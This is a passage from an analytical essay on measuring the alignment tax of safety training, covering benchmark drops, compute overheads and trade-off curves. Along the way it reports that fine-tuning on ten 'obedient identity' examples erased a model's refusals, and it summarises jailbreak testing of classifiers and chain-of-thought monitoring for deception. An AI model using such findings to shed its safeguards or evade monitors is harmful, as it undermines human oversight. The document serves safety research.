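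Failing to recover an ability this way is weaker evidence, because a better prompt might exist. Brief retraining is a stronger test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

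To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. One fictional person's birthday can't be learned from another's, so a model that had forgotten the facts would have scored close to zero. The retrained model scored nearly 100% after those 150 steps and still 96% at the end of training on the new people. The test is harder to interpret for maths, because practice on some problems can teach a model to solve others. Recovery after a handful of examples would suggest that the skill had only been suppressed, but a model that needs thousands might just be learning it.

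Researchers can also look for the ability inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. For each layer of an unlearned model, the researchers trained a decoder to generate the supposedly removed information from the layer's activations, then tested it on material held back from the decoder's training. They found that current unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than erase it. *A Lie Detector Test* instead classes unlearning as erasure, because prompts do not bring the knowledge back and its method of reading the model's internals found no more than it would for facts the model had never known. But it acknowledges that light retraining can restore some of the knowledge. A paper that describes an ability as erased should therefore name the test it used.

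Suppression can also turn into erasure as training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the deleted rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude longer. The time until suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the internal representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would thus double the time until suppression and quadruple the time until decay, so the ability would stay hidden but intact for longer. Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

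A lost ability can even return by itself. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pretrained a model on two sets of facts and fine-tuned it on new facts that resembled only one of them. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined. They argue that the new training first shifts all the stored facts in the same direction, which hides them but preserves their positions relative to each other. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored the old facts. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) also edits the weights of fine-tuned models, which partly restores damaged abilities without retraining.

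If safety training behaves the same way, a developer who measured the tax during the collapse would find a much larger tax than one who trained for longer. This is a conjecture because neither Luo's nor Palit's experiments used safety training.

The plain score is still the right measure for judging a finished product, provided that the test prompts resemble the customer's. Experiments can show how much of a loss is recoverable, but whether a recoverable loss counts toward the alignment tax depends on what the developer wants to know.

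### The choice of unaligned model

Model A scores 4 points below the base model and 8 points below the helpful-only model, and both figures are correct. Learning to follow instructions raised the score by 4 points and safety training lowered it by 8, so only the comparison with the helpful-only model isolates the loss from safety training.

The choice of starting model can change a decision. As a share of the unaligned model's score, model A's loss is 5.7% if the developer starts from the base model and 10.8% if the developer starts from the helpful-only model. Only the second figure exceeds the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive. The helpful-only model seems the better starting point for judging whether a competitor could gain by skipping safety training, because the competitor would presumably still teach its model to follow instructions. Few customers want a raw base model.

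Base models are also hard to test. Harmon and colleagues gave their base models solved examples just to teach them the answer format. The researchers suggest that much of the apparent gain from instruction training comes from models making better use of what they had already learned. So some of the 4-point gap between the base model and the helpful-only model might reflect how easy each is to prompt rather than how much maths it can do.

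The choice of baseline cancels out when a developer compares two training methods by simple subtraction, but not when the tax counts only losses. If two safe models score 71% and 73%, both have a tax of zero relative to the base model's 70% and appear equally good, but their taxes are 3 points and 1 point relative to the helpful-only model's 74%.

### The safety gained

The benchmark drops of models A and B can be compared because both models comply with 5% of harmful requests. Suppose the developer gives a third model less safety training, and it scores 69% on maths but complies with 40% of harmful requests. Its drop from the base model is 1 point, the same as model B's, although it is much less safe. A developer who cared only about minimising the drop could skip safety training.

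Reporting safety as a second number solves part of the problem. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a capability loss and an alignment gain, which is the increase in how often the model gives a higher probability to the answer people preferred than to the one they rejected. Two numbers are enough to compare methods when one method is at least as good on both. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* claims such a result for rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. The paper reports that this maintained safety and raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, and by 21.2% on another safety dataset. When one method is safer and the other more capable, comparing them requires either a fixed safety level or a trade-off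 curve.

Reporting a separate safety score helps less if that score partly measures capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both capability and training compute, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. This overlap would also distort a measurement of the tax. If a safety test partly depends on knowledge or reasoning, safety training that damages those abilities will lower both scores and look less effective than it was.

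However, these correlations come from comparing different models and may not hold when a single model is trained further. The s1.1 results in *Safety Tax* showed the opposite pattern, with reasoning training raising both the model's benchmark scores and its rate of harmful answers. Two years after Ren and colleagues, *EvalSafetyGap* reviewed 373 studies and concluded that researchers still understood the relationship between capability scores and robust safety poorly. It recommends reporting the two separately, not as a single combined score. Developers who follow that advice should still check whether their safety test tracks capability.

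A safety score can also make a gain look more lasting than it is. Llama 2 7B Chat resisted every harmful request in a test by Zheng and colleagues, but training it on ten examples that gave it a new, absolutely obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to zero. Training on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. If ten examples can undo the safety gained, a developer who releases the weights may be accepting the alignment tax for very little protection.

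### How much each test counts

Most developers want a model to do more than maths, so they have to combine drops on several benchmarks. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* takes an unweighted mean of its capability benchmarks, which treats a point on each as equally valuable. To see how much this matters, suppose the invented example also includes a translation test. Model A loses 4 points on maths and 1 on translation, while model B loses 1 on maths and 6 on translation.

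| Weight of maths in the average | Model A's drop | Model B's drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 2.0 |

Model A has the smaller tax with equal weights, but model B does if maths gets more than 62.5% of the weight. Larger tests would measure the four drops more precisely but wouldn't show which weighting is right. The weights can change by accident. If a developer adds two more maths tests to the suite and takes a simple mean, the weight of maths rises from 50% to 75%.

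The same difficulty arises within a single test. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the mistakes, while a fall from 50% to 49% adds only 2% more, yet each counts as one point. Harmon and colleagues object to averaging over questions at all, because knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. On that view, the 20 maths questions that model A gained don't cancel 20 of the 60 it lost, and a tax of 4 points understates the damage.

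If one model scores at least as well as the other on every measure, publishing all the scores is enough. Otherwise someone has to choose how to weight them, preferably before seeing the results. A company could base the weights on how often its customers make each kind of request. OpenAI did something similar when it compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on its customers' prompts, since common requests counted for more. A tax measured this way applies to those customers, and a hospital or a software company might face a different one. Developers could instead convert each loss into something they already budget for, such as the extra compute needed to recover it.

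## The tax as extra compute, labour or time

If making a model safe lowers its maths score by 4 points, the developer can often recover some of them, for example by having the model attempt each question several times and keeping the best answer. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the resources needed to recover it.

Leike separates three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs than an unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and money spent aligning the model, such as researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

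The formula covers only the performance tax. Suppose the unaligned model scores *Z* on some task and the aligned model scores less. If the aligned model needs *T*% more inference compute (compute spent on answering, not on training) to get back to *Z*, the tax is *T*%. Leike's examples use best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the best. Writing *n* answers instead of one on a share *f* of tasks gives a tax of

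$$T = 100\,f\,(n-1).$$

Generating two answers for every task therefore means a tax of 100%, as Leike says. Leike gives a tax of 40% for generating four answers on 10% of tasks, but the formula gives 30%, because one of the four replaces the answer the model would have written anyway. The tax is 40% only if the developer looks at a single answer first and then generates four more.

Leike estimated that InstructGPT probably cost OpenAI 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He said that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but that by 2022 OpenAI could produce a fairly good aligned model within three months because it could reuse code and data. He doubted that this saving would last, because models that attempt tasks too hard for people to judge will need new alignment methods.

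### The invented example in compute

Safe model A answers 66% of the maths questions correctly and the base model 70%. Suppose that each of model A's answers is right with an independent probability of 0.66, and that a perfect checker picks the better of two. A second answer helps only when the first is wrong and the second is right, which happens 0.34 × 0.66 = 22.4% of the time. To gain 4 points, the developer needs a second answer on

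$$f = \frac{0.04}{0.34 \times 0.66} \approx 0.178$$

of the questions, so model A's tax is about 18%. The same calculation gives model B a tax of about 5%. Measured from the helpful-only model, the two taxes are 36% and 23%. With score differences, model A's disadvantage against model B was the same whichever unaligned model the developer started from. In compute it changes slightly, from 13.2 percentage points to 12.3.

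The tax also depends on how efficiently the developer uses the compute. A perfect checker could inspect the first answers to those 178 questions before the model writes any more. It would find about 61 wrong, and second attempts at those 61 would recover the same 40 questions for a tax of 6%, plus whatever the checking required. Users would wait longer for the answers that needed a second attempt. Leike's formula should therefore specify that *T* is measured for the available method that needs the least extra compute.

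A real model's answers to the same question are not independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Suppose model A always gets 60% of the questions right, always gets 28% wrong and has an even chance on each of the remaining 12%. It still scores 66% with one answer per question. Two answers per question raise the score only to 69%, and reaching 70% takes a third answer to two-thirds of the questions. The score cannot exceed 72% however many answers the model writes, so it cannot match the helpful-only model's 74%.

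Checkers also make mistakes. If exactly one of two answers is right and the checker identifies it with probability *q*, the gain from a second answer is multiplied by 2*q* − 1. A checker that is right 80% of the time raises model A's tax from 18% to 30%. If the checker is right less than about 59% of the time, model A can't match the base model's score even by writing two answers to every question.

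| How model A regains its score | Tax from base model | Tax from helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, perfect checker | 18% | 36% |
| Same, with a second attempt only after a wrong answer | 6% | 12% |
| Independent answers, checker right 80% of the time | 30% | 59% |
| Some questions always wrong, perfect checker | 167% | Unattainable |

Maths is a favourable case because software can check many answers, whereas no comparable check exists for an essay or a business plan. Alignment might also make further attempts less useful, since instruction training seems to make a model's answers to the same question more alike.

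Solved examples in the prompt can also recover a suppressed ability, and the extra text takes relatively little inference compute to process. If the ability has been erased, so that the chance of a right answer is zero, every further attempt fails and *T* is infinite. Measuring the tax in compute therefore distinguishes losses that take little compute to reverse from permanent ones, which a score difference does not do.

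The formula can also give large negative values. Leike reports that on prompts from OpenAI's customers, people clearly preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model gave better answers with less than 1% of the compute, which makes the tax lower than −99%. Leike notes that the comparison leaves out any loss from content restrictions.

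### Paying for reasoning that others can check

A second model can monitor a reasoning model by reading what it writes before its answer and looking for signs of deception or cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a case where easier monitoring takes extra compute. A small model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning makes its behaviour easier for the monitor to predict. But the small model uses more inference compute in total, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax".

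To measure the tax, the researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of about 100. They gave every model reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, then tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. They measured capability as the average pass rate on three benchmarks, and interpolated between effort levels to compare two models at the same capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smaller model needs a tenth as much compute per token but writes 15 times as many tokens to reach the larger model's pass rate. It then uses 1.5 times as much compute as the larger model, so the tax is 50%.

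This is close to Leike's formula, except that the safer option is a different size of model instead of the same model after safety training. OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. If the developer would otherwise spend the additional compute on letting the larger model think for longer, choosing the smaller one gives up a little performance. The tax is measured in compute when capability is held fixed, and in points when compute is held fixed.

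Both versions leave out the longer wait for an answer, which OpenAI says may matter to some developers. The researchers also trained each model only once, and one model looked out of line with the rest, so chance in training could explain part of a measured tax.

### The running cost of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that read what users type and what its Claude models write, and block exchanges that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic produces the classifiers' training examples using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to inference compute and 0.38 percentage points to the share of real requests refused.

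In return, the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the source of these results, reports that the 0.38-point rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That rise is about 19 refusals.

The 23.7% is a different quantity from Leike's *T*. It is the cost of running the safeguard, not of regaining lost performance, so nobody has to assume anything about repeated attempts or perfect checkers to measure it. Engineers can also reduce it directly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs, setting the compute of the earlier one to 100:

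| Design | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads answers in context | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if suspicious | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

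The probe in the last design applies a simple formula to Claude's internal activations. It adds almost no compute because Claude computes those activations anyway. Only about 5.5% of exchanges look suspicious enough to go on to the classifier. That design was also the hardest to attack, although the last three vulnerability rates are based on two, five and one discoveries, too few to rank them with confidence.

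The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute the earlier classifiers used, not of Claude's own compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, which fits, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less compute to run.

The fall in refusals is less impressive than the announcement suggests. The announced fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is measured against an earlier system on earlier traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the other designs refused less. The announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, and some of those refusals may have been justified.

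Extra compute can't recover these refusals, because the classifier is likely to block a second attempt too. The refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues measured classifiers that targeted chemical weapons. If 2% of requests concerned chemistry and all the extra refusals were among them, an average of 0.38% across all requests would mean that 19% of chemistry requests failed. Leike counts the loss of legitimate uses as a performance tax, citing OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than its competitors and saw less adoption, though he notes that the products differed in other ways too.

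The 1% overhead also leaves out labour. To find weaknesses, Anthropic had people attack an early prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours and the final design in the table for an estimated 1,736 hours. It paid $55,000 in prizes after a public demonstration in February 2025. In Leike's scheme these are development taxes. They don't grow with every question Claude answers, so their share of the cost shrinks as more people use the model.

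A low average overhead can hide very large overheads on a few actions. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* notes that using 100 times the usual resources on 0.1% of an AI system's actions raises total resource use by only about 10%. The post proposes reserving slow, heavily vetted systems for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. Someone has to identify those tasks, however, and screening every task may take more resources than handling the ones flagged. In Cunningham and colleagues' third design, the small classifier that read every exchange accounted for about 77% of the total compute, even though the larger one used three times as much per exchange. The probe solved that problem for weapons questions, but dangerous actions by an AI agent may be harder to recognise.

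### A tax that changes with capability

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt asks how much spending on safety a technology needs as it becomes more powerful, whereas the taxes so far each describe one model. The paper plots the total safety spending needed to avert the danger against total spending on capability. The tax at any point is the safety total divided by the capability total.

Some safety problems have solutions that remain cheap to apply, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings, so the required spending levels off. Others, such as computer security, require more spending as the technology grows. Most problems combine the two. Suppose that making AI safe takes a $50 million research programme plus 1% of developers' spending on capability. As a share of capability spending, the tax is 51% when they have spent $100 million, 6% at $1 billion and 1.5% at $10 billion. A developer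 who measured the tax only at the start would greatly overestimate its long-run level.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because weak systems need little protection, then rise to a peak and settle at a steady level once there is nothing more to discover about safety. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether developers can agree to pay it. A tax that never exceeded 0.1% would be fairly easy to accept, while one that required a thousand times as much spending on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination.

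A sudden rise in the required tax is also harder to meet than it looks from the totals. Suppose capability spending goes from $1 billion to $1.1 billion while the required tax goes from 5% to 10%. Required safety spending then rises from $50 million to $110 million, so the developer must spend an extra $60 million on safety alongside the extra $100 million on capability.

A single curve requires a sharp line between safe and unsafe, so Cotton-Barratt also draws several curves, one for each level of risk people might tolerate. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, the curves lie far apart, and the same resources could be more than enough or far too little.

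### How much developers choose to pay

What safety requires and what developers spend on it can differ. In the economic model of Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If *X*ₚ is the compute spent on performance and *X*ₛ the compute spent on safety, then performance *p* and safety *s* are

$$p = b\,X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = a\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

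Here *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance, and *a* and *b* are constants. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. θ is the size of the tax, and better performance makes safety harder to achieve when θ is positive and easier when it is negative.

Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race. The winner collects a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms everyone. Jensen and colleagues use computer simulations to find how developers would split their compute if each responded as well as possible to the others.

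The main result is that, among identical developers, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Multiplying both kinds of spending by *c* multiplies the odds of safety by *c* to the power α − θβ. With α = β = 0.5 and starting odds of 9, four times the compute raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 95% if θ = 0, leaves it at 90% if θ = 1, and lowers it to 82% if θ = 2. The paper's introduction reverses the condition on θ, but the equations support the version given here.

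In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the required tax grows with capability when θ is above the same threshold, α/β, and shrinks when θ is below it. To double performance at constant safety when θ = 1, a developer needs four times as much compute for both performance and safety, so a tax of 10% stays at 10%. When θ = 2, the developer needs 16 times as much for safety, and the tax rises to 40%.

Subsidies have less predictable effects. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because that developer can win easily even while being careful. A small subsidy can make the race closer or faster and reduce safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that making discounts conditional, for example on passing a safety audit, would probably be much better.

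A lower tax doesn't guarantee safer systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes an earlier model by Trager, Bova and others in which researchers find a cheap way to make AI safer and share it with everyone. Companies then spend the saving on building more powerful and riskier systems, and competition can wipe out the whole safety benefit. The exception is a company for which more performance is already prohibitively expensive, because it can only spend the saving on safety.

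UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms join the race. In markets with few firms, giving them more resources can improve safety, so restricting compute isn't always the right policy. The share of resources that firms devote to safety is a poor measure of the alignment tax, because it can fall when a rival enters, even if the technical problem hasn't changed.

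All these results depend on assumed relationships. Jensen and colleagues had good evidence that performance follows a power law in compute, but acknowledged that there was far less research on whether safety does. Without an estimate of θ for real systems, the model can't predict whether more expensive compute would help.

### The case for resource units

A developer can put a price on extra compute, labour and time and add them up, but there is no comparable way to add a 4-point benchmark drop to a month's delay. Suppose answering questions costs the developer in the invented example $10 million a year. With independent answers and a perfect checker, regaining the base model's maths score costs about $1.8 million a year for model A and $0.5 million for model B. If model B's training method costs $2 million more to develop, it pays for itself after about a year and a half. If it also delays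 the release by a month, at a cost of $1 million in lost profit, that becomes about two years and three months. This calculation includes all three of Leike's taxes.

The same approach can combine losses on different tests into a single total overhead, but percentages can't always be added. If model A's extra answers also pass through classifiers that add 23.7%, the two overheads multiply, and the total is 46% rather than the 42% you would get by adding them.

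Measuring a tax in money also helps show whether it is affordable. A 10% tax might drive customers away, but Leike thought a far larger one could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. If that research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to 11%.

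## The tax as a trade-off curve

A benchmark drop and a compute overhead both describe one particular safe model, so they include any damage a poor training method caused. A trade-off curve excludes that damage because it shows the highest capability attainable at each safety level. The alignment tax is then the capability lost even in the most capable model at a given safety level.

### The definition

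Choose a set *M* of models, for instance every model a developer could train from one base model with a fixed amount of data and compute. Let *C*(*m*) be model *m*'s score on a capability test and *S*(*m*) the percentage of harmful requests it does not comply with, so that complying with at most 5% means a safety level of *s* = 95. The tax at safety level *s* is

$$T(s) = \max_{m \in M} C(m) \;-\; \max_{m \in M,\; S(m) \ge s} C(m).$$

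The last term, plotted against *s*, is the trade-off curve.

That constrained maximum comes from research on training methods. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) maximise *R* subject to *G* ≥ *b*, where *R* is the average helpfulness of a model's answers minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, *G* is the answers' average safety score, and *b* is the required minimum. The paper doesn't subtract this maximum from the unconstrained one or call the difference a tax. The subtraction is the standard way in optimisation to measure how much a constraint lowers the maximum, and the properties below are also standard.

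The tax can't be negative, because every model that meets the safety requirement is also in the full set, so the best model in the full set scores at least as well as the best safe one. It also can't fall as *s* rises, because every model that meets a stricter requirement also meets a looser one. Both properties depend on using the same set of models for both maxima. A developer who allowed a year of computing for the safe models and a month for the unsafe ones could easily get a negative result.

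The slope of *T* is the cost of one more point of safety. To find it, replace the requirement with a price λ per point of safety and maximise *C*(*m*) + λ(*S*(*m*) − *s*). At the right price, λ*, the best model just meets the requirement. This price is the Lagrange multiplier. Raising *s* slightly lowers the maximum by λ* times the increase, since small adjustments to the model and the price make no first-order difference at the optimum. The multiplier is therefore the marginal tax:

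$$T'(s) = \lambda^*(s).$$

Suppose the tax in the invented example were *T*(*s*) = 5((*s* − 20)/75)² points. It is zero at *s* = 20 and 5 points at *s* = 95. The slope at *s* = 95 is about 0.13, so reducing compliance from 5% to 4% would lower the maths score by another 0.13 points, twice the average loss per point of *s* between 20 and 95. Below *s* = 20 the requirement makes no difference because the helpful-only model already meets it, so both the tax and the multiplier are zero.

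Wachi and colleagues give conditions under which a suitable price exists. Some model must exceed the safety requirement by a margin ξ, which they consider easy to arrange, since a model that refuses anything doubtful is very safe. They also let the model assign any probability to any answer, a freedom that no real network has. If π* is the best model that meets the requirement and π̄ is the safer one, they show that

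$$0 \le \lambda^* \le \frac{R(\pi^*) - R(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

The marginal tax, meaning the performance lost for the next point of safety, is at most the average loss per point in moving to a safer model. If the best model at 5% compliance scored 69% on maths and another model scored 68% at 2% compliance, the marginal tax would be at most a third of a point. If the only safer model refused everything, including the maths questions, the limit would be about 14 points, which is too loose to be useful.

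With only a few models to choose from, the curve is a series of steps, and choosing by a fixed weight on safety can miss the best model. Suppose the developer has the helpful-only model, model B and a third model that scores 71% and complies with half of harmful requests. The third model is the best choice for a developer who will accept at most 50% compliance, but no weight selects it. It beats the helpful-only model only when a point of safety is worth more than 0.1 points of maths, and it beats model B only when a point of safety is worth less than about 0.04. Wachi and colleagues warn against fixing the weight λ in advance for this kind of reason, and call the mistake the "scalarization fallacy".

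### Splitting model A's drop

Take the helpful-only model, with its 74%, as the best unsafe model in the set. Safe model A scores 66%, a fall of 8 points. If *C** is the best score attainable at 5% compliance, the fall splits into two parts:

$$74 - 66 = \underbrace{(74 - C^*)}_{\text{tax}} + \underbrace{(C^* - 66)}_{\text{due to A's method}}.$$

Nobody knows *C**, but model B scores 69% at the same safety level, so *C** is at least 69. The tax is therefore at most 5 points, and at least 3 points of model A's fall are due to its training method. If a new method reached 72% at 5% compliance, the tax would be at most 2 points, and at least 6 points of model A's fall would be due to its training method.

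Subtraction already showed that model B's method was 3 points better. The split also shows that safety doesn't require losing those 3 points, though it might require losing the other 5. The definition also requires comparing with the best unaligned model, which rules out the base model because it scores only 70%.

The same reasoning applies to the published results for s1.1, the reasoning model that Huang, Hu and colleagues trained on two safety datasets. If their four models make up the whole set, the curve has four steps:

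| Harmful answers allowed | Best of the four models | Average score | Tax within this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.4% | s1.1 before safety training | 63.4% | 0 |
| 30.8% | s1.1 after SafeChain | 56.3% | 7.1 |
| 16.7% | Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 22.6 |
| 0.8% | s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 30.9 |

The third step shows that a curve can move without any new training. A developer could send each request at random to either the SafeChain model or the DirectRefusal model. With an even split, the pair would give harmful answers 15.8% of the time and average 44.4% on the benchmarks, making it both safer and more capable than the Qwen model. The tax at that safety level is then at most 19.0 points. Random assignment can reach any point on the straight line between two models' scores, so a new method should at least beat that line to count as an improvement.

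Some measured losses involve no tax. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a Qwen model lost both safety and accuracy under a method meant to preserve safety. Ordinary fine-tuning had already produced a safer and more accurate model, so the whole loss came from the method.

### How measured gains fit

Negative measured taxes, such as InstructGPT's gain on RTE, are common. Suppose a safe model in the invented example scored 76%, 2 points above the helpful-only model, while complying with only 5% of harmful requests. The benchmark drop would be −2 points. But the best score with no safety requirement is taken over all models, including the safe one, so it is at least 76%. If no other model scores higher, the tax is zero, and the 2 points are the gap between the helpful-only model and the best score.

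Under the fixed-safety definition, the tax never goes below zero, even if alignment work produces the gains that *The case for a negative alignment tax* predicts. Such a gain raises the best score with no safety requirement. This is the right way to count it if the worry is a competitor who ignores safety, because the competitor can copy the useful technique and skip the rest. A company deciding whether its alignment team pays for itself should still look at the negative benchmark drop.

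A gain in helpfulness scores can also come from the judge. In early experiments, Wachi and colleagues used the same risky prompts to test both helpfulness and safety, and found that the judge rated safety-trained models as more helpful than people thought they were. The final experiments used 129 harmless prompts to test helpfulness and 83 risky ones to test safety.

### Curves from averaged weights

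Researchers usually draw a curve by varying one setting of a training method and plotting the resulting models. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this for a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first trained it to follow instructions, then repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one a reward model rated highest and trained on it. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later, so stopping early would have improved both the reward and those scores.

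They then compared ways to limit the damage, including early stopping, penalties on changing the weights and training only a small number of added parameters. The best was also among the simplest. If θ₀ is the model's weights before this training and θ the weights after it, model averaging uses

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta,$$

and varying α from 0 to 1 traces a curve. At a given reward, the averaged models kept more of their benchmark scores than models from nearly all the other methods. Replaying pretraining text, the kind of remedy OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed text as alignment data. Lin and colleagues suggest that this was because the replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

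They attribute this to the two sets of weights relying on partly different features of the text. Any of these features can fail, but a model that draws on both sets is less likely to have all its features fail together. Averaging should help most where the two tasks need similar features, which they expect in the early layers. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They therefore split the layers into three blocks and chose a separate α for each, keeping the mean α fixed and maximising the reward. This moved the curve further out, although six or nine blocks worked slightly less well than three, probably because of overfitting.

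The layered version also improved two publicly released models that others had already aligned. With Zephyr-7B-β, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%, while reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. All three could rise together only because the released model lay inside the curve, which means some of its benchmark drop was avoidable.

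The horizontal axis in these experiments is reward, a predicted preference for answers that are both helpful and harmless. A developer can't use it to find the tax at 5% compliance, because a more helpful but less safe model could get the same reward.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) applied the same idea to the loss of calibration, which accuracy scores don't measure. In a well-calibrated model, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Instruction training made Gemma 3 models overconfident. The paper merged the weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions, and as the share of the instruction-tuned version increased, instruction-following improved and calibration worsened. The merged models did better than a straight line between the two original models' scores, and recovered some of the variety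 in the base model's answers.

Merging can also make specialist models safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolated between the weight changes from training in a technical field and those from alignment. The resulting models were safer and kept their usefulness in the field.

### Training to a stated requirement

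Averaging starts from finished models and accepts whatever safety levels they yield. Constrained training starts from the level a developer wants. Wachi and colleagues show that the best model under their safety requirement has a simple form. If π_r is a model already trained to be helpful, *g*(*x*, *y*) the safety score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and β the weight of the penalty for straying from the starting model, then

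$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_r(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda^*}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\right).$$

Suppose the helpful model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, and the safety score is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. Compliance then falls to about 17% when λ*/β = 3 and about 3% when λ*/β = 5.

A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and safety afterwards, which the paper calls SACPO. Lowering β/λ in the second stage makes the model safer. Wachi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, using more than 30,000 expert comparisons, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of the starting model. Safety improved substantially while helpfulness fell slightly, and varying β/λ produced something close to a trade-off curve. With as few as 83 prompts per test, the standard error of a win rate can exceed 5 percentage points, so neighbouring models on that curve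 are hard to rank.

The order of the two stages sometimes affected the results, though in theory it should not. Using a different algorithm for the safety stage also gave much worse results, which the researchers could not explain. A curve drawn from such experiments therefore depends on the training method as much as on the model. To avoid retraining for every value of λ, they also averaged the weights of the helpful model and a deliberately over-cautious one, which worked well.

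If every answer to a maths problem is equally safe, the exponential factor in the formula is the same for all of them and cancels. The ideal safe model would then answer exactly as the helpful one does and get the same maths score. The 5-point gap between the helpful-only model and model B would come from the limits of real networks and training, in which a change made for one prompt affects the answers to others.

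### Approaching the curve from the other end

Chen and colleagues start from a safe model, fine-tune it for a new task, and measure both safety and capability as training error. In one of their two strategies, the developer minimises the error on the task data plus λ times the error on a set of safety examples, so λ again sets how much weight safety gets. The original safety data may be unavailable, so the developer often has to use a substitute.

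Their first theorem limits the safety lost to a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, plus terms for the mismatch between the substitute and the original data. Even a very high price on safety can't remove the mismatch. The second theorem limits the capability gap *G*_f, the error on the task beyond the lowest possible:

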